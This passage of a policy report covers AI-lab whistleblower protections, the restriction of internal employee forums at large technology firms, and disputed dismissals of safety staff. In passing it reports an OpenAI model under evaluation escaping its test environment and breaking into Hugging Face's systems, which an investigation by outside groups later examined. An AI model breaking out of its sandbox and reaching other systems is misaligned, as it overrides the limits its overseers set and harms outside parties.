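The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects a much wider range of people, including employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former workers. It sets minimum rules that each member state writes into its own law. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel and acknowledge each report within seven days. An impartial person or department must then follow up on the report and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement.

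Under the directive, only authorized staff may learn the reporter's identity, or any detail that could reveal it, unless she consents or the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case. The directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, while California requires large developers to accept them.

An employee in the EU can go straight to the authorities without reporting internally first. They should also give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public with legal protection in three situations:

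- She has reported to the authorities, with or without trying the company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to think there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to think the authorities would be no use or that going to them would lead to retaliation, perhaps because they are colluding with the company or someone could destroy the evidence.

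Nine days before a launch, the second condition could matter most. If the company plans to let anyone download the model, the engineer could argue that the damage would be irreversible, because the company can't take the model back after release. The argument is weaker if customers can use the model only through the company's servers, because the company could switch it off.

If she suffers harm after reporting, the court presumes it was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had good reasons. In California, employees have to show a link between the report and the harm before the burden of proof shifts to the employer.

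Since August 2, 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Before then, a whistleblower's concern had to fall within another field the directive covered, such as product safety or data protection. Kodama and Chen note that the new protection covers people whose employment contracts are governed by EU law, so a transatlantic company's biology testers may have different rights depending on which office hired them. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen, so a tester in Paris would not have to wait for a launch before reporting a concern.

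The engineer may also find it easier to identify a breach, because she has a published standard to cite. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and most of the leading developers have signed a code of practice for doing so. According to Kodama and Chen, the code calls for adequate computing power and staff for the evaluators, and recommends that they have at least 20 business days with a model before its release. Her colleagues stopped testing because another team needed the computers. That doesn't prove a breach, since "adequate" is open to argument and companies such as Meta, which declined to sign, can comply in other ways.

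Signatories also promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, and they explicitly count negative evaluations as retaliation. The European AI Office, which supervises these developers, takes reports through an online tool. Courts have had only four months to apply the directive to the AI Act, so it is still unclear how well a dismissed researcher would fare.

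Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, outside the EU. Britain's 1998 whistleblowing law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that reporting it is in the public interest. They don't have to identify a broken rule or expect as many as 50 casualties.

### The federal bill

American law has no nationwide equivalent for AI workers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would create one, and it has sponsors from both parties. Its lead sponsor, the Republican Chuck Grassley, introduced it on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. In June 2026, the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed that referral as the latest action. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that twenty-two groups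 have written to the committee's chairman in support.

The bill's supporters have looked for a faster way through Congress. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The protections do not appear to have become law by early December.

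The bill would help people SB 53 leaves out. It would protect anyone working on AI who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. According to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, the bill would cover former as well as current employees, and the defense amendment explicitly includes contractors. Workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, and the company could not use an employment contract to force the dispute into private arbitration.

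Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded AIWI, show the difference using the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model under evaluation got out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection, because the danger was serious but perhaps not illegal or catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues' comparison with SB 53 is slightly unfair, since they mention only its casualty threshold. SB 53 would have covered the warning if the employee had reasonable cause to think that OpenAI was breaking its own published framework.

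Congress is also considering broader AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws, so California's protections would probably survive even if one passed.

### When telling the boss was not enough

The federal bill's protection for internal reports matters because of a Supreme Court case, *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Paul Somers, a vice president at a data center company, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company fired him, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The act forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and awards them double back pay.

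In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers because he had reported only to his employer, and Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The justices did not decide whether his suspicions were right or why the company had fired him. If he had sent the same information to the SEC before he lost his job, Dodd-Frank would also have protected his internal report.

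Another law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, did protect internal reports about securities fraud, but an employee had to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation, and Somers missed that deadline.

The decision gave employees of listed companies a reason to contact the SEC early, even if they trusted their managers to fix the problem. Lawmakers can avoid creating this incentive by protecting internal and external reports equally, as SB 53 and the EU directive largely do. But the case still shows that reporting a concern internally first may not be legally safe for an engineer, even when it is the responsible thing to do.

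### Inside first or outside first

The two routes have different strengths:

| | Internal report | Report to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours if it reaches the right person, though legal deadlines allow months | Usually weeks or months |
| Expertise | Colleagues know the model and the test | Officials may have to find experts and request data |
| Independence | Investigators are on the payroll and may own shares | No financial interest in the launch, but possible political pressure |
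| Confidentiality | Colleagues can often guess who complained | The employer may not see the report, but questions from officials can give clues |
| Legal protection | Depends on the law and on who received the report | Usually stronger, if the concern and the agency are covered |

One reason to raise a concern internally first is that colleagues have context a regulator lacks. If another team has already run the full test on a similar model, a colleague could tell the engineer within minutes. A regulator would have to ask the company for that information and might spend a month investigating a problem that didn't exist. If the problem is real, someone inside the company can free up the computers that afternoon.

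Her report may also contain dangerous details, such as a log of which biology tasks the model completed. The log could help someone planning an attack, and every additional copy could leak. This is a good reason not to give it to a newspaper, but a weaker reason to keep it from officials. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must weigh the risks to public safety and national security before passing a report to another agency. The law doesn't require them to weigh the risk to the employee's anonymity before doing so, although it does require this for the Attorney General's annual report.

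If an employee reports a concern internally first, the people she accuses may control the inquiry. If her team lead deleted alarming results, an internal report could give him time to delete the rest. If the chief executive ordered a test to be shortened, the investigator's career depends on the person under investigation. Even an honest inquiry can reveal who complained, and a manager who learns this before any regulator is involved can move her to a project where she no longer has access to the evidence.

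These objections are strongest when she suspects deliberate misconduct by senior people. If she has seen an executive falsify results, for example, she may have good reason not to report it internally first. The objections are much weaker when she has an honest doubt about a test, because nobody has an obvious reason to destroy evidence and she needs an expert's answer. She should therefore normally start with internal channels when she has a sincere technical doubt.

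She could also do both. With nine days left, she might report internally in writing on the first day, ask for an answer by the fourth, and go to the Attorney General on the fifth if she hears nothing. The Attorney General would probably not act before the launch, but the company would have had a fair chance to fix the test, and she would have a dated record of her report.

External safety auditors may soon become a third kind of recipient for employees' concerns. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire such auditors by December 31. An auditor could combine technical access with some distance from the launch team, though the company would still pay the auditor. SB 53 doesn't list outside auditors among the people to whom an employee can safely report, so she might also need to send her report to her manager or a federal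 authority to be sure the law protects her.

### How an outside route strengthens the inside one

An internal channel works better if managers know that an employee they ignore can take her concern outside the company. The expected cost of ignoring her is g × s × L, where g is the chance that she goes to a regulator, s is the chance that the regulator then finds a violation, and L is what that finding would cost the company.

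Suppose L is $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, and s is 0.4. If the engineer is too frightened to report externally and g is only 0.05, ignoring her has an expected cost of $20,000. If the law protects her well and g is 0.5, the expected cost rises to $200,000. If running the other 140 tasks would cost $50,000 in computing time, a manager who cared only about money would ignore her in the first case and finish the test in the second, without her having to contact the regulator.

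By the same arithmetic, a $200,000 expected penalty won't persuade the manager to fix the problem if doing so would delay the launch and cost $20 million. To change that decision, bad publicity, lawsuits or a government order to halt the release would have to make L far larger. The manager must also believe that the employee might report externally, so a protection that staff don't know about or don't trust does little to improve the internal channel.

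An outside route gives the engineer much the same leverage as Hirschman's threat of exit, without requiring her to resign. It can also lead managers to see every tester as a possible source for a regulator or a journalist, and so to show test results to fewer people. Fewer employees would then be able to notice that 140 tasks are missing.

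## Open discussion forums at technology companies and their restriction

When managers show test results to fewer people, fewer people can notice a missing test. Some large technology companies instead spent years letting most of their staff read about and debate each other's work. They ran open forums such as mailing lists, message boards, chat channels and all-hands meetings, where any employee could question the leaders.

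### What a forum can do that a hotline can't

If five testers separately report the shortened biology test to an integrity line, only the compliance team knows there are five. If they posted on a forum instead, each would see that four colleagues share her doubt. Students in Asch's conformity experiments found it much easier to contradict the group when one other person did so too.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model explains why it matters whether people can see others act. In the model, each person joins in once a certain number of others have. Suppose ten testers doubt a test. The first will speak up regardless, the second once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second tester instead waits for two people, the first speaks alone and the other nine stay silent, even though only one tester has become slightly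 more cautious. A moderator who deletes the first post would also keep the other nine silent. On a hotline the chain can't start, because nobody sees the earlier reports.

A forum also reaches people the engineer would not think to ask, such as a colleague whose team ran all 400 tasks on a similar model last month. When an executive replies on the forum, the whole staff can judge the answer.

For an AI lab, the most serious drawback of open forums is leaks. In a hypothetical example, each reader of an engineer's post has a 1% chance of knowing a fact the engineer lacks and a 0.1% chance of passing the post to an outsider. If an event has probability q for each reader and readers act independently, the chance that it happens with at least one of N readers is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

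| Readers | Someone knows the missing fact | Someone leaks the post |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Going from 200 readers to 3,000 adds little expertise and makes a leak nearly certain. There is some value in more people seeing the leaders' answer, but a lab doesn't need its whole staff to check a biology test.

Forums have other drawbacks. Hundreds of people can turn on one colleague in an afternoon, and arguments take up working time. Posts also leave a record under the writer's name, which can help her prove that she spoke up but can also be used against her by her employer. In December 2020, Google cited an email that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru had sent to an internal mailing list as a reason for ending her job immediately.

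### Google before the restrictions

Google went further than most companies in letting its staff argue. At weekly all-hands meetings called TGIF, employees questioned the founders and voted on which questions they most wanted answered. They also had thousands of mailing lists and, from 2010, a message board for captioned pictures called Memegen. Two engineers created Memegen, according to HR Grapevine's *Google to limit employee messaging forum features* (2024). Staff used it to criticize their bosses bluntly and to joke about layoffs.

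The openness could be hard on individuals. In 2017 an engineer, James Damore, circulated a memo arguing that Google's efforts to recruit more women hurt the company. Fortune (2017) reported that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other leaders published long responses, and that other employees posted memes supporting their female colleagues. Colleagues Damore had offended could see that many people were on their side. Google then fired him, and employees who agreed with him could see that they might lose their jobs if they said so.

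The following year, employees used the forums to oppose Project Maven, under which Google supplied AI to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Staff were discussing the project on an internal mailing list before the press reported it, and more than 4,000 signed a petition to stop it. Google held a debate on the contract, with both critics and executives taking part, and repeated it for staff in other time zones. In June 2018, the company said it would not renew the contract.

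Google issued new rules the same month for the email groups and message boards of its 80,000 employees. 9to5Google calls them the company's first explicit set of rules for internal discussion. They limited offensive language and personal attacks and made offenders subject to discipline, but did not bar employees from criticizing a military contract.

The forums were of little use against a project most employees hadn't heard of. In August 2018, The Intercept reported that Google was secretly working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for the information they needed to make ethical choices about their work. Pichai discussed the project at an all-hands meeting, and someone leaked the executives' remarks to a *New York Times* reporter, who posted them on Twitter during the meeting. Google told the US Senate in July 2019 that it had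 ended the project.

Google's Dragonfly project shows the trade-off between internal debate and secrecy. Google had kept the project secret, so most employees could debate it only after The Intercept exposed it. When executives then explained themselves to staff, their explanations also reached the public, which gave them a reason to say less next time.

### From moderation to fewer meetings

On August 23, 2019, Google published broader community guidelines. The company objected to "disrupting the workday to have a raging debate over politics" (Morris, 2019, *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates*). *Google Doesn’t Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (Bloomberg Law, 2019) reported that the company was also building a tool for flagging posts and hiring a team of moderators. If moderation failed, Google could close a forum, take away someone's right to post or read, or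 discipline them, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

Google told Business Insider that its old procedures were no longer adequate for handling disputes among more than 100,000 full-time employees. This explanation is plausible, since a mailing list that works for 500 people who know each other may become unbearable when 50,000 strangers use it.

In the guidelines, Google also warned employees about speaking out against company projects, telling them, "Don't assume you have the full story." This is sensible advice for an engineer who doesn't know whether another team ran the missing tasks, but it is also very close to the belief Detert and Edmondson found among silent employees, that you need solid data before you speak. On a good forum, the engineer can get the full story by asking in public.

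The rules applied to mailing lists and all other internal conversations. When Gizmodo asked how Google would decide that a debate was "raging" or "disruptive", a spokesperson said the community management team would have to assess it. An employee couldn't know in advance whether a heated thread about a product launch would break the rules, and a cautious one would avoid it.

In November 2019, Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, cut the company's all-hands meeting, TGIF, from weekly to monthly and limited it mainly to products and business strategy, with separate town halls for workplace questions. He blamed a coordinated effort to leak the meetings, and said that only about a quarter of employees still watched them. These reasons are connected, because executives who expect a leak give dull answers, and employees then lose interest in attending.

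### What the labor board cases covered

Google's rules also had to comply with US labor law, which protects most private-sector employees when they act together over pay or working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this law, handled several disputes about speech at Google.

In January 2018, a lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board concluded that Google had fired James Damore lawfully, because it fired him for parts of his memo that the law didn't protect. In September 2019, Google settled another case and agreed to post a notice reminding employees of their right to discuss workplace issues. In December 2020, the board's staff issued a complaint alleging that Google had unlawfully monitored and fired employees who had been organizing. One of them, Kathryn Spiers, had written a browser pop-up that told colleagues about their labor rights when they opened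 the community guidelines. Google said it had fired people for breaking its security rules.

Under these cases, the law probably protects the engineer and her colleagues if they post about unpaid overtime before a launch. But if she posts that 260 biology tasks aren't enough, she is criticizing the product rather than her working conditions, and may have to rely on a whistleblower law instead.

### Memegen loses its counters

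Google changed Memegen, its employee message board, in 2024 after months of arguments about the war in Gaza. WRAL's *Google to Tone Down Message Board After Employees Feud* describes removing the thumbs-down button as the main change. Google also removed the counter showing how popular a post was. According to HRKatha, the company said that employees had asked for the changes and that groups had been using downvotes to bully people by burying their posts.

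In Granovetter's terms, these two changes have opposite effects. Removing the thumbs-down button makes it harder for a hostile group to hide an unpopular post, so the first person to object has less to fear. But without a counter, she and her readers can't see how many people agree. An engineer who saw a thousand thumbs-up on a meme about a rushed launch would have known that she wasn't alone, and the people who clicked would have risked almost nothing.

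By the US election that November, Google had barred all political posts on Memegen. Employees got around the ban with memes that hinted at the election without naming it, as Business Insider's *Googlers poke fun at a policy against making election memes* (2024) reported.

Employees continued to criticize Google's products on Memegen. 404 Media obtained a meme from May 19, 2026, the first day of the company's annual developer conference, that mocked its new AI features as "entirely new ways to slop". Other memes complained that AI was bad at writing code and made the employees' work harder, while Pichai was boasting that AI generated 75% of Google's new code. So a ban on politics doesn't have to silence complaints about the technology. However, mocking a coding tool is safer than accusing a team of shortening a biological weapons test, and even these posts carried some risk. The reporter redrew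 the memes before publishing them so that managers could not use the images to trace his sources. He also wrote that he had heard, but could not confirm, that Memegen had led to firings in the past.

### Topic bans at Meta and Microsoft

Meta's staff argued on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook. In May 2022, after a draft Supreme Court opinion on abortion leaked, the company restricted discussion of abortion there. Naomi Gleit, a senior executive, said that people had too many sensitivities about the subject at work, according to The Hustle. Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's second most senior executive, had publicly defended abortion rights on Facebook the day before.

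On December 6, 2022, Meta's head of people, Lori Goler, announced wider "community engagement expectations". The barred topics included abortion, gun rights and vaccines (Robison, 2022, *Meta bans staff from discussing ‘very disruptive’ topics*). Employees later complained that moderators removed posts without a clear explanation, and some formed a group called CEE Watch to track the removals (Telecom Live, *Facebook parent Meta’s rules*).

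Meta's rules also restricted what employees could say about its board. After the company appointed Dana White, the head of a martial arts league, as a director in January 2025, moderators took down some employees' comments about him, including ones about alleged domestic abuse. A member of the employee relations team reminded the forum that the rules did not allow "criticizing, or antagonizing our colleagues or Board members". Meta told HR Brew (2025) that other critical posts had stayed up. But a board is supposed to oversee the executives, and treating criticism of directors as rudeness makes it harder for staff to ask whether those directors are fit for the job.

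In May 2025, Microsoft began to hold back internal emails containing words such as "Gaza" after employees wrote to tens of thousands of colleagues to protest against its contracts with the Israeli military. Microsoft said it wanted to spare people who hadn't signed up for political discussion, and that it had a separate forum for those who had. Protesters continued to disrupt the company, and in August some occupied its president's office. In September, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its services after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. In November, it added a form to its reporting portal for concerns about how its technology was used.

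### Debate and secrecy at OpenAI

OpenAI employees hold most of their discussions on the messaging app Slack. Former employees told Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, that all 3,000 people then at the company used it constantly. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution* quotes Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, as recalling that he received about ten emails in his entire time there. He also wrote that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and other leaders regularly joined in on Slack, so employees could hope for a reply from them.

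French-Owen described several Slack workspaces at OpenAI with layers of permissions, so not everyone could read everything, according to Gizmodo. Access to secret projects was even more limited. Under "information tenting", only employees cleared for a project may learn about it. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that during development of the o1 model in 2024, only cleared staff could discuss it in shared office space, and some people found the rules almost impossible to work with. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system separated even senior employees from each other and slowed collaboration.

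OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up that work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The company told reporters that it was investing in security generally and not reacting to a particular incident, The Decoder reported. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to restrict dissent, and it has good reasons to keep a model's design from spies. But the effect on the engineer is much the same as if it had restricted discussion. If 60 people are in the tent for her model, she can't ask the other 2,940 about it, and the colleague who knows about last month's full test may be in a different tent.

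A lab could limit this damage by giving each launch a discussion channel and requiring the responsible team to answer objections there. The channel would be open to the launch reviewers, testers from other projects, and everyone with clearance, which might come to 200 readers (the middle row of the table).

OpenAI also has a fast private channel meant to speed up work. Employees who hit an internal bottleneck can write to a "friction" address, and Forlini (2026) reports that the resulting process can override almost anything a team is doing, often with Altman's or Brockman's authority. The engineer whose team stopped testing because it had lost its computers might get them back this way, since the loss is arguably a bottleneck. However, her colleagues would learn nothing from the exchange, including whether anyone answered her.

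In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's researchers were still arguing with their leaders, sometimes in public. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some of the researchers had openly criticized. A spokesperson told Curi that there was a lot of debate inside the company and that this was a good thing. Curi explains that researchers can argue this way because the best of them are so scarce and well paid that they have great leverage over their employers. A tester whom the company could replace in a month doesn't have that leverage.

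OpenAI fired three safety employees it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that until that week staff had been able to disagree openly and raise safety concerns. They said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, because nobody knew whether conduct that had been normal a month earlier could get them fired. OpenAI told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information, as reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

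The letter comes from people who had a grievance and were no longer at the company to see how their colleagues behaved. But their request that OpenAI spell out how employees may work with outside safety organizations makes sense regardless of who was right about the firings. Vague secrecy rules do the most harm to debate because they also lead people to avoid conversations that the company would have allowed.

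### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Less is known about the forums at the other two labs. Anthropic's general forum for concerns is open to staff, but the company hasn't published who can read which channels or how often leaders answer. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei said he speaks to the whole company every two weeks from a document of a few pages and takes questions. He also writes to staff on Slack, and any message in which he gives his honest reasons could become public. In July 2025, *Wired* published one in which he explained why Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states despite his misgivings.

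Employees can leak frank internal posts, but outsiders can also get them by breaching a company's systems. In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that outside security researchers had accessed some of its internal systems and reached data that included Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). The researchers used an AI agent to find the way in.

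Some Anthropic employees have disagreed with the company publicly. For example, several endorsed public criticisms made by Jacob Coxon, a departing researcher. No reporting shows whether Anthropic has narrowed access to its internal discussions as OpenAI has.

Google DeepMind is the hardest to assess. Its Launch Review forum approves releases and isn't a place for open argument. After nearly 200 of its employees signed a letter in May 2024 about Google's military contracts, staff asked executives to address it at a town hall. *Time* reported that the chief operating officer cited existing commitments in reply, and that some signatories didn't consider this a meaningful response.

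### Does dissent shrink or move?

Companies that restrict a forum usually hope for less conflict, while their critics predict that the conflict will move to private chats, petitions and the press. The case histories contain some support for the critics:

| Restriction | What employees did next | Why the link is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first forum rules, June 2018 | The Dragonfly letter in August, and a walkout by 20,000 people in November | News about China and about sexual harassment set these off |
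| Google's ban on election posts, 2024 | Coded memes | It shows evasion, but not how many people stayed silent |
| Meta's topic bans, 2022 | A group to monitor removals | The group objected to the moderation itself |
| Microsoft's email filter, May 2025 | An office occupation in August | Protesters had disrupted company events before the filter |
| OpenAI's tenting and firings, 2024 to 2026 | A public letter, and leaks to Mills about internal fears at both OpenAI and Anthropic | Mills gives no separate count of sources for OpenAI, and fear of the newest models could explain the leaks on its own |

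In every case, the company restricted its forums when employees were already angry, so any increase in protest afterwards might have happened without the restriction.

It is also unclear whether employees leak as a substitute for arguing in internal forums. If they go to the press because they can't argue at work, restricting forums should increase leaks. But the Maven petition grew out of an internal mailing list, and somebody leaked executives' remarks about Dragonfly from an all-hands meeting. In these cases, open forums gave organizers an audience and provided material for leaks. If that pattern is more common, restrictions could reduce both internal argument and leaks, and a company with little visible dissent might have lost its critics without addressing their concerns.

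Outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference because they see only the dissent that leaks. Suppose employees write 100 critical posts a year on a forum and leak five stories. After a restriction, they write 30 posts and leak 15 stories. Newspaper readers would conclude that dissent had tripled, although the total had fallen from 105 to 45. The 70 missing posts might include dozens of trivial complaints and one concern about a biology test.

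A company could test the effects of a new rule by first introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its forums and comparing the two halves after six months. It would need to count technical objections separately from political arguments, and to ask employees in a confidential survey whether they had held back a doubt about the work. None of the companies discussed here appears to have published such a comparison.

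## Dismissals and exit agreements at Google and OpenAI

Employees decide how much to say on a forum partly by watching what happens to outspoken colleagues. If one loses her job, they have to guess why, because employers almost never admit to firing someone for dissent and usually cite a leak, a breach of security rules or bad behavior toward a coworker.

The reason a company gives for firing someone who raised concerns may be true. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO. Outsiders who have only these two statements can't tell whether the accusation is true or the company invented it.

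A company can retaliate against an employee and still give a true reason for firing her. Suppose ten engineers break a rule by emailing work files to their private accounts, and the company fires only the one who objected to a launch. She did break the rule, but she would still have her job if she had not objected.

### Six tests for a disputed dismissal

Courts deal with this uncertainty through burdens of proof. Other people can look at six kinds of evidence:

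- The concern and its audience: what did the employee object to, and did the managers who fired her know about it?
- Timing: how soon after the objection did she lose her job?
- The stated reason: is it specific, and has the employer stuck to it?
- Comparable colleagues: what happened to people who did the same thing but had not objected to anything?
- Written process: did the employer tell her the charge in writing and let her answer it before deciding?
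- Outside review: has anyone who doesn't work for the managers involved seen the evidence?

How the company treated comparable colleagues is usually the most informative evidence, because it can show that the reason given for a dismissal was true but applied selectively. It is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to get, since companies keep disciplinary files private.

People tend to notice the timing of a dismissal most, and it can be strong evidence of retaliation. Suppose an outsider knows only that a company dismissed an engineer within a year of her report, and puts the chance of retaliation at 20% (odds of 1 to 4). He then learns that the dismissal came within three weeks of the report. If ordinary dismissals are spread evenly over the year, about 6% fall in those three weeks. If half of retaliatory dismissals do, this timing is nearly nine times as likely under retaliation, which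 raises the odds to about 2.2 to 1, or a 68% chance.

But the calculation works only for someone who rarely objects. An employee who criticizes her company every week will have criticized it shortly before it fires her, whatever its reason, so the timing is not evidence of retaliation.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they worked with outside academics on a paper about the risks of large language models, such as their energy use and their tendency to absorb prejudice from their training text. In October, Google approved the paper for submission to a conference. In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

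Gebru wanted to know who had objected and why. She told her managers that if they didn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed a list for women in Google's research division and their allies. In the email, she described how the company had treated her and urged them to stop writing documents about diversity that changed nothing. On December 2, a manager replied that Google accepted her resignation, effective immediately, because parts of her email to the list did not meet its expectations of a manager.

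Google and Gebru still disagree about whether she resigned. Google said she had given an ultimatum that included a demand to name everyone the managers had consulted about the paper. Gebru said she had only offered to discuss leaving and that Google fired her. At the least, Google responded to a discussion of a future departure date by making her departure effective that same day.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave staff a different account of the quarrel over the paper. He said the team had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient. Both complaints could be fair. The case is still unusual because Google's stated reason for ending her job at once was her email to colleagues, not the late submission.

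Mitchell publicly criticized Google's treatment of Gebru. In January 2021, Google locked her out of her account, saying that someone had used it to move thousands of files to outside addresses. She had reportedly run a program to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google fired her on February 19 for breaking its code of conduct and security rules, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about inequality and Gebru's dismissal.

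Google's charge against Mitchell was much more specific than its case against Gebru, and the company stood by it. A company might fire anyone responsible for putting thousands of its files in outside accounts. But the alleged offense grew out of the dispute, since Mitchell seems to have been collecting evidence of unfair treatment. The engineer with the shortened biology test could get into the same trouble by copying the test log to prove her point.

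### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The company fired him in April 2024 along with Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company's stated reason was leaking. It also notes that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman the previous November.

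Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models, and had shown it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a serious security incident, he sent it to two board members. He said human resources then gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

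Aschenbrenner had also sent three outside researchers a document on how to prepare for very advanced AI. He said he wanted their comments, had removed anything sensitive and was doing what colleagues often did. OpenAI considered this a leak. According to Aschenbrenner, when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said that a lawyer had questioned him about his loyalty, and that the company had told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him again, because of the security memo.

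OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, had led to his departure, and it disagreed with much of what he said about its work.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for taking a safety concern to its own directors, which makes this case the closest to what the engineer fears about going over her managers' heads. However, nearly all the detail comes from him, and his alliance with Sutskever gives Altman's supporters a possible motive unrelated to security. Izmailov also lost his job in the same episode, though no one has reported that he wrote a memo, and this fits OpenAI's explanation a little better than Aschenbrenner's.

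### The exit agreements of 2024

A company also has some power over former employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release giving up legal claims against the company. The release contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date and forbade them to mention that the clause existed.

Departing employees were under pressure to sign because they could lose their equity. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits, and these units made up much of their pay. Under the company's documents, someone who didn't sign within 60 days could lose even the units that had already vested. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the sales in which staff sold their units. Because OpenAI was a private company, someone excluded from those sales might have no way to turn valuable units into cash.

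Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. He expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would give up that much for the right to criticize a former employer. Even if someone with the same stake thought there was only a 5% chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat to cancel the equity, their expected loss would be $85,000.

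The news site Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms on May 17, 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision allowing it should not have been in the documents, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and that Altman had signed. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but his signature made his explanation harder to believe.

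Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. It also removed the clause from its standard paperwork. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

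The threat of losing equity could keep former employees quiet without being carried out, so it means little that OpenAI never took anyone's equity. The threat also affected people who still worked there. An engineer deciding whether to object would learn most about the risk from someone who had objected and then left, but that person could not safely tell her about it or even explain why they were being evasive. Staff had to judge the risk from the kind of rumors that Morrison and Milliken describe.

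### Three dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the break-in for six days.

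Korbak was the technical contact for METR during that investigation. Balesni also ran talks with other companies about how to keep advanced models monitorable. Wang, who had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Wang also coined the term "pacing", which the organizers of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition adopted.

On October 8, the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In posts on X the same day, each of them described the reason OpenAI had given:

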